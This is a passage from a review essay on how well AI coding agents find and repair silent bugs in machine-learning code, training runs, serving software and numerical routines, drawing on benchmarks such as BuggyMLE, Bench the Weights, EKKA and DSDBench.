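Bugs can also be harder to repair when they interact. In *CodeWalk*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) combined existing coding problems, including real bugs whose fixes touch the same file, into larger ones. All the leading models did worse as more problems were combined, and by more than independent failures would predict. In the sharpest drop, the strongest model solved 94% of single problems but only 35% of combinations of three, compared with the 83% expected if failures were independent. The collection also includes proofs and questions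 about running time, so these figures can't be applied directly to machine-learning bugs.

### Bugs hidden from validation, and realistic bugs

Every model that Wu and colleagues checked bug by bug fixed a smaller share of the bugs hidden from validation, such as the off-by-one label index, than of the other bugs. Having the target score helps the agent little with these hidden bugs, because the target is a test score and the agent can compute only a validation score, which looks normal even with the bugs present.

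A program for detecting insults in online comments shows how this can mislead an agent. Its only bug adds random noise to the test predictions just before saving them. The validation score was 0.804 and the target was 0.809. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, mistook this tiny gap for the bug's effect, adjusted a text-processing setting and finished without opening the source file that contained the bug. It recovered 72% of the clean score.

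Bugs in the last stage, where the program formats and writes its predictions, were the hardest for most models to fix. Opus 5.5 fixed 76% of them, Sonnet 5.5 69%, the older Sonnet 5 19% and Qwen3.5-9B 4%.

Wu and colleagues also examined whether their bugs resemble real mistakes. Claude Opus 5 rated each bug from 1 to 5 for how plausibly a competent engineer could make it by accident. Nearly half of the bugs in the three easier tiers scored 4 or 5. In one of the top-rated bugs, the program switches the network into training mode only once, before the first epoch, instead of at the start of every epoch. It switches to evaluation mode to measure the validation score after that epoch and never switches back, so the other 44 of the 45 epochs run in the wrong mode. The bugs at the low end of the scale are sabotage, justified in a comment by an invented fact about the data.

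A machine-learning engineer who had not seen these ratings judged 27 of 30 randomly chosen bugs plausible in a real repository. This suggests that the individual bugs are realistic, though it is only one person's opinion. Determining whether the mix of bugs resembles what goes wrong in practice would require bugs from real projects.

The more realistic bugs were harder for all ten models checked this way. Sonnet 5 completely removed the injected lines for 16% of the bugs rated 4 or 5 for realism, against 27 to 28% of the rest. Sabotage tends to look odder than a realistic mistake, which looks like a choice somebody might have made. The overall share of bugs fixed would therefore probably be lower if every bug were realistic.

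### A small model trained to repair such bugs

Wu and colleagues used the same method to make training data, and the results help distinguish finding bugs from raising scores. They first trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate 2,724 successful repairs by larger models and 411 by a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. They then trained it by having it attempt repairs on 40 repositories, with 1 to 5 hunks of damage at first, then 10 to 12, and finally 30 to 34. None of the 22 test programs appeared in training.

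| | Qwen3.5-9B | After training | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full repair, 1 bug | 13.6% | 72.7% | 95.5% |
| Full repair, 5 bugs | 0% | 22.7% | 31.8% |
| Full repair, 10 bugs | 0% | 18.2% | 13.6% |
| Bugs fixed, 10 bugs | 15.0% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Recovery, 10 bugs | 48.8% | 81.1% | 92.2% |

In programs with ten bugs, the small trained model and Opus 5.5 fixed the same share of bugs, but Opus recovered 11 points more of the score. This is most likely because Opus is better at building models and made up for the bugs it missed. The small model fully repaired four programs, just one more than Opus.

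The researchers faced the same gap between restoring the score and fixing the bugs when they trained the model. In the first stage, the reward depended mainly on the score. Later, they gave half the reward for progress and half for the share of bugs fixed. This reward was not enough by itself, since versions trained with it on only easy or only hard programs did worse on all three of the easier tiers than the version that moved from easy to hard.

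Some of the gain may come from learning how BuggyMLE's injectors tend to write bugs. But the trained model also improved from 24% to 33% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of real issues in ordinary software. At least part of the skill is therefore general. The model was no better overall at writing machine-learning programs from scratch. In the tier with 23 to 60 bugs, it repaired no program completely and reached its turn or context limit in every run.

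### How well the size of the repair predicts difficulty

Wu and colleagues conclude more broadly that "code structure, rather than model identity, drives coding benchmark difficulty". They base this on their Code Complexity Index, which combines ten features of each benchmark. They take the typical value of each feature, put the features on a common scale and average them within three groups: the size of the repository, the links between its files, and the size of the required change. They then fit a weight for each group to models' solve rates and add up the weighted averages. Finally, they rescale the sum so that the easiest of eight public benchmarks gets 0 and the hardest gets 1.

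In a linear fit, this index accounts for 95% of the variation in average solve rate across the eight benchmarks (R² = 0.951), while the size of the change alone accounts for 76%. Repository size has a positive weight, so for a change of a given size, the fit predicts a higher solve rate in a larger repository. The authors attribute this to benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which have large repositories and small fixes.

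Eight benchmarks is a small sample for a formula with three fitted weights. Even three columns of random numbers would, on average, explain 43% of the variation among eight points. The paper tested for this by predicting each benchmark's average with a formula fitted to the other seven. The predictions were off by 4.8 percentage points on average, so the pattern is more than an accident of fitting.

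The meaning of this pattern is less clear, because the benchmarks differ in much more than the size of the change. At the extremes, the average solve rate is 71% on SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair a reported issue, and zero on ProgramBench, where they rebuild whole programs from scratch. The index therefore partly measures the difference between fixing existing code and building a new program.

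BuggyMLE's own results show that the choice of model matters, contrary to the claim that it hardly does. In the one-bug tier, every model worked on the same buggy programs, and the full repair rate ranged from 4.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 95.5% for Opus 5.5. Training raised one small model's rate from 13.6% to 72.7% without any change to the code. Stronger models generally did better within a benchmark, but model strength doesn't explain the differences between benchmarks, because each leaderboard includes both stronger and weaker models.

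The index also ignores whether a bug affects the validation score, even though this had a large effect on repair. More bugs mean a larger change, so part of the decline across the tiers is due to compounding. Large repairs are hard for Sonnet 5.5 mostly because it has to make many correct fixes in a row. This supports the optimistic view in one respect, since an agent that can fix each bug separately might get through a long list by checking repeatedly. But once the score looks right, nothing prompts an agent to keep checking.

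### Repairing a network's weights

In Bench the Weights, agents make the opposite mistake of discarding correct repairs because they trust the score. Faro and colleagues tested agents on 42 public networks whose trained weights (parameters) had been altered, so there was no faulty code to find. The networks handle language, images, sound and other kinds of data, and each has between 1 million and 230 million weights.

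Another agent had placed two or three bugs in each network, changing at most 3% of the weights. The bugs move, reorder or change the sign of what the network has learned, so an exact repair always exists. In a toy example, a two-layer network recognises handwritten digits. One bug mirrors six first-layer units, so that they respond to strokes flipped left to right. The other makes the second layer read these units' outputs in the wrong order. Undoing only one of the bugs recovers almost none of the lost score.

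For every problem, the researchers required that undoing any one bug recover less than 20% of the lost performance, and that workarounds such as deleting the damaged part or refitting a layer recover less than 50%. They also dropped eight finished problems because simple tricks could solve them.

The agent under test had 25 minutes and could run the network 50 times, on up to 1,024 examples each time. It could inspect and edit weights but not train the network. It knew the network's current score and the score of "another network with the same architecture", which was the original, unaltered network. It was not told that the weights had been altered.

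Faro and colleagues' recovery measure uses the same formula as BuggyMLE's progress, but without the limits at 0 and 1. If a network's accuracy is 71% originally, 12% after the damage and 49% after the repair, its recovery is (49 − 12)/(71 − 12), or 63%. BuggyMLE uses the name "recovery" for a different formula, which would give 69% here, and 17% for an agent that did nothing. Faro and colleagues count a problem as solved when their measure reaches 75%. Workarounds stay below 50%, so a solved problem should nearly always mean that the agent understood the damage and reversed it.

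| Model | Average recovery | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.0% | 28.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33.1% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 27.7% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20.4% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.0% | 4.8% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3.9% | 0% |

Most of the 19 models recovered between 10% and 38%. GPT-6.2 Astra is far ahead, and progress has been quick. No model released before September 2026 solved more than one of the 42 problems, but Astra, released in November, solved 30 or 31. Eleven problems remain unsolved.

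Faro and colleagues conclude that finding the bugs is the easy part. By their count, 13 of the 19 models found them in at least two thirds of their attempts. But they count the bugs as found if an agent edits any altered block of weights, or names an altered layer with the right kind of bug, even if it misses the others. Many blocks had been altered, so guesses were often right. When Sonnet 5.5 named a specific layer, it picked an altered one 84% of the time, but a random layer of the same kind would have been altered 63% of the time.

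Models most often failed by making an edit in the right place and then undoing it. In 85% of these cases the edit had not raised the score, which is expected in this test even when a first repair is correct. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept about half of such edits, and most other models kept a quarter to a third. On one damaged text classifier, Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both found the first bug. Fable undid its repair because the score had not changed. Astra kept its repair because the repaired layers now looked like the undamaged ones, and it went on to solve the problem.

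The agents' instructions are partly responsible, because they advised keeping an edit only if its gain was clearly larger than the measurement error. An agent that followed this advice strictly would discard every correct first step. The result is therefore better evidence of what happens when bugs conceal one another and the score is the main guide than of how often agents abandon good repairs in ordinary work. The better models also relied on evidence other than the score.

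There is also some direct evidence that agents treat symptoms. They often guessed that the network's final output was badly scaled and needed refitting. This guess made up 6 to 26% of their hypotheses, depending on the model, and was right only 1 to 11% of the time. The distorted output usually resulted from damage earlier in the network.

More time helped a great deal. On nine of the problems, with two attempts at each, average recovery rose as follows:

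| Model | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 11% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 28% | 50% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14% | 27% | 58% |

The two-hour agents could also run the network 1,000 times instead of 50, so the gain may have needed both the extra time and the extra runs. Faro and colleagues argue that the higher limit made little difference because Neon typically used only 93 runs, but that is still more than 50, and Opus typically used 303. Even so, these figures are good evidence for the optimistic view, because the same model could solve many of the problems it failed at 25 minutes when it had more time and runs.

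A repair can also restore the score on one task while damaging the network's other abilities. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) penalizes this damage, deducting a fifth of the points for a 10% loss on other tests. On 13 repair tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 0.40 out of 1 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.38, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.57 on the nine it attempted. These scores are lower bounds because runs flagged for possible rule-breaking count as zero until someone reviews them. When the damaged network was a language model, no agent's repair came close to what ordinary training achieves.

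## Whether models find silent bugs and broken data pipelines in real code

Real silent bugs often occur in places that the injected bugs of BuggyMLE and Bench the Weights don't cover. The most direct tests of language models on real silent bugs are small, with 17 errors in one and ten tasks in another. In both, the agent is told that something is wrong, so the tests measure whether it can find the cause, not whether it would have noticed the problem.

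### Where real silent bugs lie

Gwardys found nine silent bugs among the Stack Overflow cases, six of them outside the model. For example, one program never reset its running loss, so the total kept including old values. One of the three bugs inside a model only slowed training. The program applied softmax to the outputs before passing them to a loss function that also applies softmax.

Jiang and colleagues have released 18 of the 20 silent training errors on which they tested their own tool. The causes that Gwardys lists for them fall into these groups:

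| Where the fault lies | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training on several processors | 4 | copies of the same layer drift apart |
| Hardware | 3 | data goes missing between two graphics processors |
| The model | 3 | dropout stays on at evaluation |
| Compiler | 2 | the optimiser step goes wrong when a gradient is missing |
| Data pipeline | 2 | only the first item of each batch gets through |
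| Training loop | 1 | missing `zero_grad()` |
| Evaluation, text generation, speed | 3 | the output limit is computed before the prompt is shortened |

Half of these errors come from hardware, compilers or coordination between processors. The user's program may then be correct, so an agent that only reads the program won't find the error.

The other data-pipeline error is also hard to see in the code. PyTorch can prepare batches in several worker processes at once. Here every worker started with the same NumPy random seed, so random changes meant to vary the training images would repeat across workers. The user had called a random function in the ordinary way, so only somebody who knew how the workers start, or who compared their output, would see the problem.

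These proportions depend on where researchers collect the errors. The user's code was at fault in 19% of the 20 errors that Jiang and colleagues reproduced, but in 32% of the 88 they had studied earlier. Most of those 88 came from the issue trackers of popular libraries, where people report faults in the library. Stack Overflow probably has more mistakes in users' own programs.

The sources of silent errors are different again in software that runs finished language models. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models to many users. About half were in the code that defines the model or in kernels, the low-level routines that do its arithmetic. Another 31% were in the serving engine around the model, and 19% came purely from limited numerical precision.

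The developers found most of these faults by experiment. In over 60% of cases, they switched settings on and off to see which one mattered, or reproduced the failure in a small program. In about half of all cases, they compared the output with that of another framework. Tests in which a model only reads code therefore leave out much of how people diagnose such faults.

### How TrainCheck catches silent errors

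TrainCheck, the tool built by Jiang and colleagues, works out rules that hold in healthy training runs and checks whether a new run breaks them. It is not a language model, but its results are useful here because they show how much evidence of bugs a running program contains.

The tool first records runs of programs that should be correct, such as the official PyTorch examples. It wraps the library's functions to record every call, and it logs changes to the model and the optimiser. Saving all the parameters each time would be far too slow, so it saves a hash, a short fingerprint that is enough to tell whether two sets of values are the same.

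TrainCheck proposes rules by filling in five built-in templates from the records. One template requires certain calls to happen in a fixed order, a second requires one event to happen during another, and a third requires two values to stay equal. A healthy run might yield the rules that `zero_grad()` comes before `backward()` and that every `step()` changes the model's parameters.

Many rules hold only some of the time, so TrainCheck tries to work out when each one applies. For example, the number format of an operation's input usually determines that of its output, but not when PyTorch is switching formats automatically. For each proposed rule, TrainCheck sorts the recorded cases into those that obey it and those that don't. It then looks for a condition that is true of every case in the first group and false of every case in the second. If it doesn't find one, it discards the rule.

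During a new run, the tool logs only what it needs to check the remaining rules. It raises an alarm when a rule's condition holds but the rule is broken, and reports which one.

TrainCheck caught 18 of the 20 errors, each within one training iteration (one batch) of the fault taking effect. Three kinds of detector that watch the loss, accuracy and size of the gradients together caught only two, both in runs where the model had stopped learning completely. TrainCheck's report identified the exact root cause in 10 of the 18 cases and came close in the other eight.

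Such reports helped explain a previously undiagnosed case in which a model stopped learning after a user adapted the program to run on several processors. The program broke three rules: `zero_grad()` cleared no gradients, `step()` changed no parameters, and `step()` did none of its usual arithmetic. These violations suggested that the optimiser was holding parameters that the model no longer used. This was correct, because the user had created the optimiser before the code for running on several processors replaced the model's parameters with new ones.

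TrainCheck supplied the three clues, and the researchers combined them into an explanation and checked it. A language model might do that work well, but the researchers did not test one.

TrainCheck would probably detect a smaller share of new errors than the 18 out of 20 it detected here. The researchers designed its templates after studying real silent errors, and six of the 20 came from that study. The tool also needs healthy runs of similar code. With two runs of the same program under other settings, it detected 91% of the errors on average, but with five randomly chosen tutorials it detected 76%. It is not designed to catch poor choices of settings, such as too much dropout. The two errors it missed were a trainer that stopped early because it had miscounted its steps, and a fault confined to the code that saves the model.

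### A bug that a one-second test can reveal

A much simpler test can reveal some real silent bugs. A classifier's answer for one image should not depend on which other images are in the batch. Gwardys tests this by replacing one example in a batch and checking whether the outputs for the others change. They did change for GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used library timm.

GCViT cuts each image into windows and gives every window a summary of the whole image. Suppose that the batch contains images A and B, with two windows each. The windows are stored image by image, but the code repeats the summaries in alternating order:

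| Window | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summary it should get** | A | A | B | B |
| **Summary it got** | A | B | A | B |

Window A2 therefore receives information about image B. This shifted the outputs by up to 0.01, compared with their average size of 0.21, which is too little to notice in a loss or accuracy curve. Replacing `repeat` with `repeat_interleave` fixed the bug. The same checks found three Hugging Face models that ignored the attention mask, which marks which parts of an input are padding, so padding could change their predictions.

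An agent with a shell could write a check like this or log whether `step()` changes anything. The evidence on whether agents do this without help comes from serving software.

### Agents on 17 real errors in serving software

Google's Gemma 3 model lost nearly 30% of its accuracy on a language test when it ran in vLLM. When asked for the price of a sandwich order that came to $29, it answered $100, with plausible-looking working. The developers spent months on wrong explanations before finding that vLLM applied sliding-window attention, which limits the model to nearby text, to every layer instead of only some.

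Gu and colleagues built a test from this error and 16 other real ones in vLLM and SGLang. They gave two general coding agents, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode, the original bug report, the code and a script that reproduced the failure. The agents had to name the faulty component, such as the attention module, and could list three candidates. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old. In a single attempt, Mini-SWE-Agent named the right component about 52% of the time and OpenCode about 46%.

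EKKA, the researchers' own system, reached 80% with the same language model. Hugging Face's library usually has a slower but correct version of the model being debugged, so EKKA runs both versions on the same input and looks for the point where their internal values start to differ.

The two versions divide the work differently, so the language model first matches up the components that do the same job. Three separate steps in one version may be a single step in the other. It then writes code to put their outputs into the same layout, and EKKA computes an error ratio for each pair:

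error ratio = (distance of the suspect output from the exact output) ÷ (distance of the reference output from the exact output)

The exact output comes from running the reference version at full precision. Both versions normally run at low precision, so even a correct component's output differs slightly from the exact one. If rounding puts the reference 0.02 away from the exact output and the suspect version is also 0.02 away, the ratio of the two errors is 1 and nothing is wrong. If the suspect version is 0.34 away, the ratio is 17, which is what EKKA measured at the faulty attention step in the Gemma case.

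The error carries into later components, so EKKA looks for the first component after which the ratio stays high. It treats a single spike as a sign that it compared the wrong values. In the researchers' measurements, at least 99% of correct components had a ratio below 1.5, while faulty ones had ratios from about 3 to over 1,000.

On nine of the errors, the researchers also tried a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5:

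| System | Sonnet 4.5, one attempt | Sonnet 4.5, best of five | Haiku 4.5, one attempt | Haiku 4.5, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EKKA | 84% | 88% | 67% | 77% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 60% | 66% | 31% | 66% |
| OpenCode | 48% | 66% | 27% | 55% |

The weaker model inside EKKA did better in one attempt than the stronger model in either general agent. Both models could apparently interpret the evidence when a system organised the comparison for them, but they often failed to produce that evidence on their own. On the Gemma error, Haiku succeeded in all five attempts with EKKA, one of five with Mini-SWE-Agent and none with OpenCode. The general agents tended to stray into irrelevant code or focus on superficial differences, similar to the early fixation seen in DistDebug-Bench.

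A badly done comparison can be worse than no comparison. When the researchers removed the helper tools and worked examples for lining up outputs, EKKA's success rate in one attempt fell from 84% to 39%, even though they had given it the correct matching of components. Both general agents did better than this with the same model.

The test suits EKKA well because Gu and colleagues limited it to faults in the model code and kernels, where a correct version was available for comparison, and left out errors that needed special hardware or very large models. Naming one of three suspect modules is also much easier than finding the faulty line or repairing it. The general agents' results are still respectable for an older model, given that people had sometimes taken months on these faults, and current models would probably do better.

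The researchers also used EKKA on errors that developers had not yet resolved. It diagnosed four, and the developers confirmed all four diagnoses. In one case, SGLang produced images with garbled text because it rescaled an intermediate result incorrectly. These cases are strong evidence that a language model with the right tools can diagnose real silent errors, because there was no known answer to look up. The success rate is unclear, however, because the researchers had collected 20 open issues and do not report how many attempts failed.

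Language models can also help find silent bugs that nobody has reported. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* describes TransFuzz, which takes patterns from 7,466 old PyTorch issues and uses them to write test programs for other functions. It found 31 silent bugs in two recent versions of PyTorch, and more than half involved several functions working together. Only four of the 31 were wrong outputs, and seven were wrong messages. Nobody knows how many silent bugs those versions contain, so the share that TransFuzz missed is unknown.

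### Whole repositories with one silent bug

SilentTrain Bench, from *Aligning Autoresearch*, is closer to ordinary training code and requires models to fix the bugs. Meta's language model Muse Spark 1.1 built it in an experiment on whether agents can create good benchmarks. The bugs come from the errors released with TrainCheck and from the histories of about two dozen public projects, including PyTorch, Hugging Face's transformers library and small research programs such as nanoGPT.

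In one task, a compiled optimiser keeps using old values after a gradient disappears, which matches one of the two compiler errors in TrainCheck's collection. In another, an epoch processes no batches, which can happen when a program discards incomplete ones. With 20 examples and a batch size of 32, the only batch is incomplete. A third task involves a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each input to a few of its many parts. Such networks often add a loss term to keep the parts evenly used, and here the program leaves that term out of the total loss it reports.

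The early versions of Muse Spark's own benchmark were too easy. After five rounds of revision, Muse Spark still scored above 92 out of 100. The model that reviewed the tasks flagged the missing `zero_grad()` and the epoch without batches as well-known mistakes, explained on Stack Overflow and probably memorised.

The researchers then split the experiment in two. In one branch, Muse Spark continued alone. In the other, a person told it to set jobs lasting several hours, to use complete repositories instead of excerpts, and to grade by testing the program's behaviour. Each branch had up to ten versions in all, and the researchers kept the one on which Muse Spark scored lowest among those that passed review:

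| Model | Score without guidance | Score with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 83.8 | 48.8 |

Picking the version with the lowest score makes Muse Spark's result look somewhat worse than it is. But the score of Nemotron, an Nvidia model that wasn't used in the selection, fell the most, so the harder tasks are probably harder for models in general. It is unclear which of the three instructions made them harder, because all three were introduced at once.

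These scores combine a hidden test of the repaired program with a judge's marks for the correctness of the patch, evidence that the agent ran something relevant, and how closely the patch kept to the problem. Correctness counts twice as much as either of the other two. An agent can therefore earn points for a focused patch and a relevant test run even if its repair is incomplete, so the scores are not percentages of bugs fixed.

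The benchmark has ten tasks, one attempt at each, and no results for the leading Claude, GPT or Gemini models, so it can't show how well the best agents repair real silent bugs. It gives better evidence that scores depend on test design, since the same model looks nearly perfect on familiar bugs in short excerpts and much weaker on complete repositories. The LeetCode results for short programs may therefore also overstate how well current models debug.

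SilentTrain Bench also does not test whether models notice that something is wrong. The judge's instructions refer to a "reported behavior", which suggests that the agent is told what goes wrong before it starts. That kind of hint helped most in SWE-sweep.

### Tracing a crash through data-processing code

Faults in data pipelines often cause errors far from the code that needs fixing. For example, a program might convert a column of prices to text on line 10 but fail only on line 40, when it tries to compute an average. The fix belongs on line 10, although the error message refers to line 40.

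Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Stop at One Error?*, tested whether models can trace such failures. Their benchmark, DSDBench, has 1,117 faulty pieces of data-science code, averaging 65 lines each. GPT-4o inserted some of the bugs, and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, made others when it tried to write the code itself. One bug appears in each of 741 examples, and in about half of these the code crashes on a different line from the mistake. The other 376 examples combine two to nine bugs.

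The models read the code without running it. For each bug, they had to give the line with the mistake, the line where the program would crash, the type of error and the message that Python would print. The best results among ten ordinary language models were:

| What the model had to give | One bug | Several bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Line with the mistake | 48.3% | 21.4% |
| Line where the program crashes | 36.2% | 11.2% |
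| Type of error | 36.3% | 3.6% |

Scores drop on code with several bugs partly because each added bug is another chance to miss one, as in BuggyMLE. Qwen2.5-72B, the model that scored 21.4%, named the right line for 41.6% of single bugs. If its chances of finding two such bugs were independent, it would find both about 17% of the time.

Models that reason at length before answering did better. On a smaller sample that included only 40 examples with several bugs, OpenAI's o1-mini found the faulty lines in 35% of those examples, compared with 12.5% for the best ordinary model.

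Every ordinary model was better at finding the mistake than at predicting where the program would crash. In practice, Python prints the line where a program crashes, and a person would start debugging from there. DSDBench doesn't include that line in what it gives the models, so its scores probably understate what the same models could do with a shell. The scores are also old, since the newest models tested are from around the beginning of 2025, long before those that did so well on the LeetCode programs.

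DSDBench also covers only bugs that crash the program. Yang and colleagues ran each faulty program and discarded those that finished. They used only the hardest problems from one of their sources, because mistakes inserted into the easier ones rarely caused a crash. Some of the mistakes that didn't cause a crash may have been harmless, but others must have changed the result without an error, and these silent bugs would have been the most useful cases here.

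A silent fault in a data pipeline doesn't crash the program, so there is no failing line to trace back from. One alternative is to change one step and rerun the program. For example, if a score is too low and replacing the image-resizing step with a known good version restores it, the fault is probably in that step. Developers of vLLM and SGLang use the same reasoning when they switch settings on and off.

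The method needs a measurement that the bug affects. It fails for bugs that don't show up in validation, which every model checked in BuggyMLE fixed less often than other bugs. It can also mislead when test data has leaked into training, because removing the leak lowers the score, and an agent that keeps only changes that raise the score would undo the fix.

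## Whether models can trace numerical instability and faults in large training runs

No published benchmark appears to isolate numerical instability in training code. Researchers have measured how well language models recognise arithmetic errors in short C programs, and how well agents diagnose failures in distributed systems that do not train models. For training runs, the only evidence is demonstrations on faults that companies encountered in their own work. Agents have traced some of these faults, but nobody has measured how often they succeed.

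### How an overflow becomes NaN

In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, the largest number is 65,504, and any larger result becomes infinity. The exponential function exceeds this limit even for small inputs, since exp(11) is about 59,874 and exp(12) is about 162,755.

Softmax takes the exponential of each input and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. With the inputs 12 and 10, a naive version fails:

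| | Input 12 | Input 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True exponential** | 162,755 | 22,026 | 184,781 |
| **Exponential in 16 bits** | infinity | about 22,026 | infinity |
| **Naive softmax** | infinity ÷ infinity = NaN | 0 | NaN |
| **Exponential after subtracting 12** | 1 | 0.135 | 1.135 |
| **Softmax after subtracting 12** | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 |

Subtracting the largest input first doesn't change the true answer, because it divides the top and bottom of each fraction by the same number. The largest exponential is then exp(0), or 1, so none of the exponentials can overflow.

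Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers a far wider range, so overflow is rare, but it keeps only two or three significant digits, so small changes can be lost to rounding. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If the optimiser changes a weight of that size by 0.000005, the result rounds back to the old value. In *Plumbline*, Amazon's engineers report encountering this fault in a real run. At a learning rate of 0.000005, 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed stayed the same, while the loss looked normal.

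### Why the failure can appear far from its cause

A NaN loss is easy to notice but hard to trace. Almost any calculation that involves a NaN returns another one, so the gradients become NaN and the optimiser writes NaN into the weights. When many processors share their gradients, a NaN can spread to all of them within one step. The cause may also have begun much earlier, for example if the weights grew slowly for thousands of steps before an exponential overflowed.

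In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar delay in a training run on about a thousand processors at ByteDance. After more than 3,000 steps, an alert warned of unusual gradients. Experts spent five days switching settings and swapping routines without progress. The cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which simultaneous operation finishes first. It corrupted a few rows of one table on one processor, and only for rare combinations of input. The loss matched a correct run's at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. By the time the loss visibly diverged, most processors held wrong values.

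Such delays are not unusual. *TTrace* (2025) shows a bug in distributed training that becomes visible in the loss only after 4,000 steps. *SIGMA* (2025), from a Microsoft team, describes a model that collapsed at step 30,000, although its parameter sizes were already abnormal at step 6,000. Even faults that appear early can take a long time to diagnose. The same team needed four days to diagnose a numerical bug in an attention routine, though the bug had wasted less than an hour of training.

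The OpGuard tool shortens this search by comparing the suspect run with a reference run. It records a short fingerprint of the values at each major operation and reports the first operation where the two runs aren't bit-for-bit identical. It has helped diagnose 20 production bugs at ByteDance, in minutes instead of days. Like the TrainCheck tool of Jiang and colleagues, it uses no language model, but it produces the kind of evidence an agent would need.

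Hardware faults can also cause these failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes the company's procedure for a NaN loss. The company first tests the processors and the network. It then runs one training step of the same reference model on every machine, with the same input, and removes any machine whose result differs. If all the results match, it tries again, then returns to an earlier version, and finally replays the failure.

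### Arithmetic errors in short programs

Numerical faults are common enough to justify a separate benchmark. *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025) counted 1,530 reports about numerical stability and precision, roughly 6% of the bug-related issues it examined.

The closest thing to such a benchmark is *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (Taldir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 language models on 90 C functions of 10 to 30 lines. Each function came with specific inputs, making 1,130 cases in total. The models could not run the code and had to identify which of six types of error, if any, would occur for each input.

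The researchers scored the answers with F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed errors:

F1 = 2 × correct reports ÷ (2 × correct reports + false alarms + missed errors)

A model scores 0.8 if eight of its ten reports are correct and it misses two other errors. The best recent models scored above 0.90. The 17 models averaged 0.83 on division by zero, 0.65 on underflow (a result too small to store at full precision) and 0.61 on cancellation, where subtracting two nearly equal numbers leaves mostly rounding error.

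Models also tended to miss overflows partway through a calculation when the correct final result was an ordinary number. In the naive softmax, for example, the correct outputs are 0.88 and 0.12, so the inputs and expected output give no sign of the overflow.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference to scores. Qwen 3 32B scored 0.67 when the prompt only named the error types, and 0.89 when it also defined them and asked for an explanation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b disagreed with the program that supplied the reference answers in 86 cases, and the model was right in 28 of them. The researchers then changed the test code so that the program would catch the errors it had missed.

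These success rates were measured on a much easier problem than debugging a failing training run, because the models received the inputs that cause the error. In training, the values that cause errors come from weights that have changed over thousands of steps, so an agent would have to measure those values.

After recognising an unstable formula, somebody also has to replace it without changing its meaning. For example, 1 − cos(*u*) loses precision when *u* is small. At *u* = 0.0001, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the cosine to 1 and returns 0, although the true answer is about 0.000000005. The equivalent formula 2 sin²(*u*/2) avoids the subtraction and gives the right answer.

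*Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* (Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar, 2026) tested four models on 2,037 such formulas. The models made 67.2% of them more accurate, compared with 93.7% for Herbie, a conventional program built for this task. They improved 79 of the 129 formulas that Herbie could not, usually by applying a known identity like the one above. But in more than 46% of cases, the model's new formula was not equivalent to the old one. In training code, a repair like that could remove the NaN but make the code compute something different without raising an error.

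### Silent bugs in the PyTorch compiler

A program can be numerically sound as written and become unstable when a compiler translates it. PyTorch's compiler turns a model into faster low-level code. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, searched 2,542 issues and found 116 confirmed bugs that made compiled models give wrong outputs without an error. One of them kept the language model OLMo from converging in training. Most of the bugs fall into six kinds:

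| What the compiler does wrong | Bugs | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandles operations that overwrite existing data | 25 | loses track of which variables share memory |
| Generates wrong low-level code | 23 | numerical instability or mismatched precision |
| Breaks a complex operation into the wrong simple ones | 21 | changes what the operation computes |
| Records the model's operations incorrectly | 18 | fails to follow custom operations |
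| Confuses how data is laid out in memory | 14 | skips a compatibility check |
| Reuses an outdated compiled version | 5 | misses a change in the model or its input |

In an example of the last kind, a small program reads the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 one number at a time, but its compiled version returns 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. The compiler has reused old code that did not account for the program's counter.

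Numerical instability or mismatched precision caused 13 of the 23 code-generation bugs. Six of the bugs in which the compiler breaks operations down wrongly came from numerical instability or overly aggressive optimisation. Numerical problems therefore account for between 11% and 16% of the whole collection. The 13 code-generation bugs appeared when a single sensitive function, such as tanh, received extreme values. An agent could test for them with a few lines of code if it suspected the compiler.

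Li and colleagues used a language model to find new bugs of these kinds. Five existing testing tools had together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in the researchers' benchmark. Li and colleagues' tool, AlignGuard, has a language model rewrite existing tests to include conditions that triggered past bugs. It found 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority. As with TransFuzz, the share of bugs that AlignGuard missed is unknown. The experiment also didn't test whether a model could trace a failed training run back to the compiler.

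### Diagnosis from training curves

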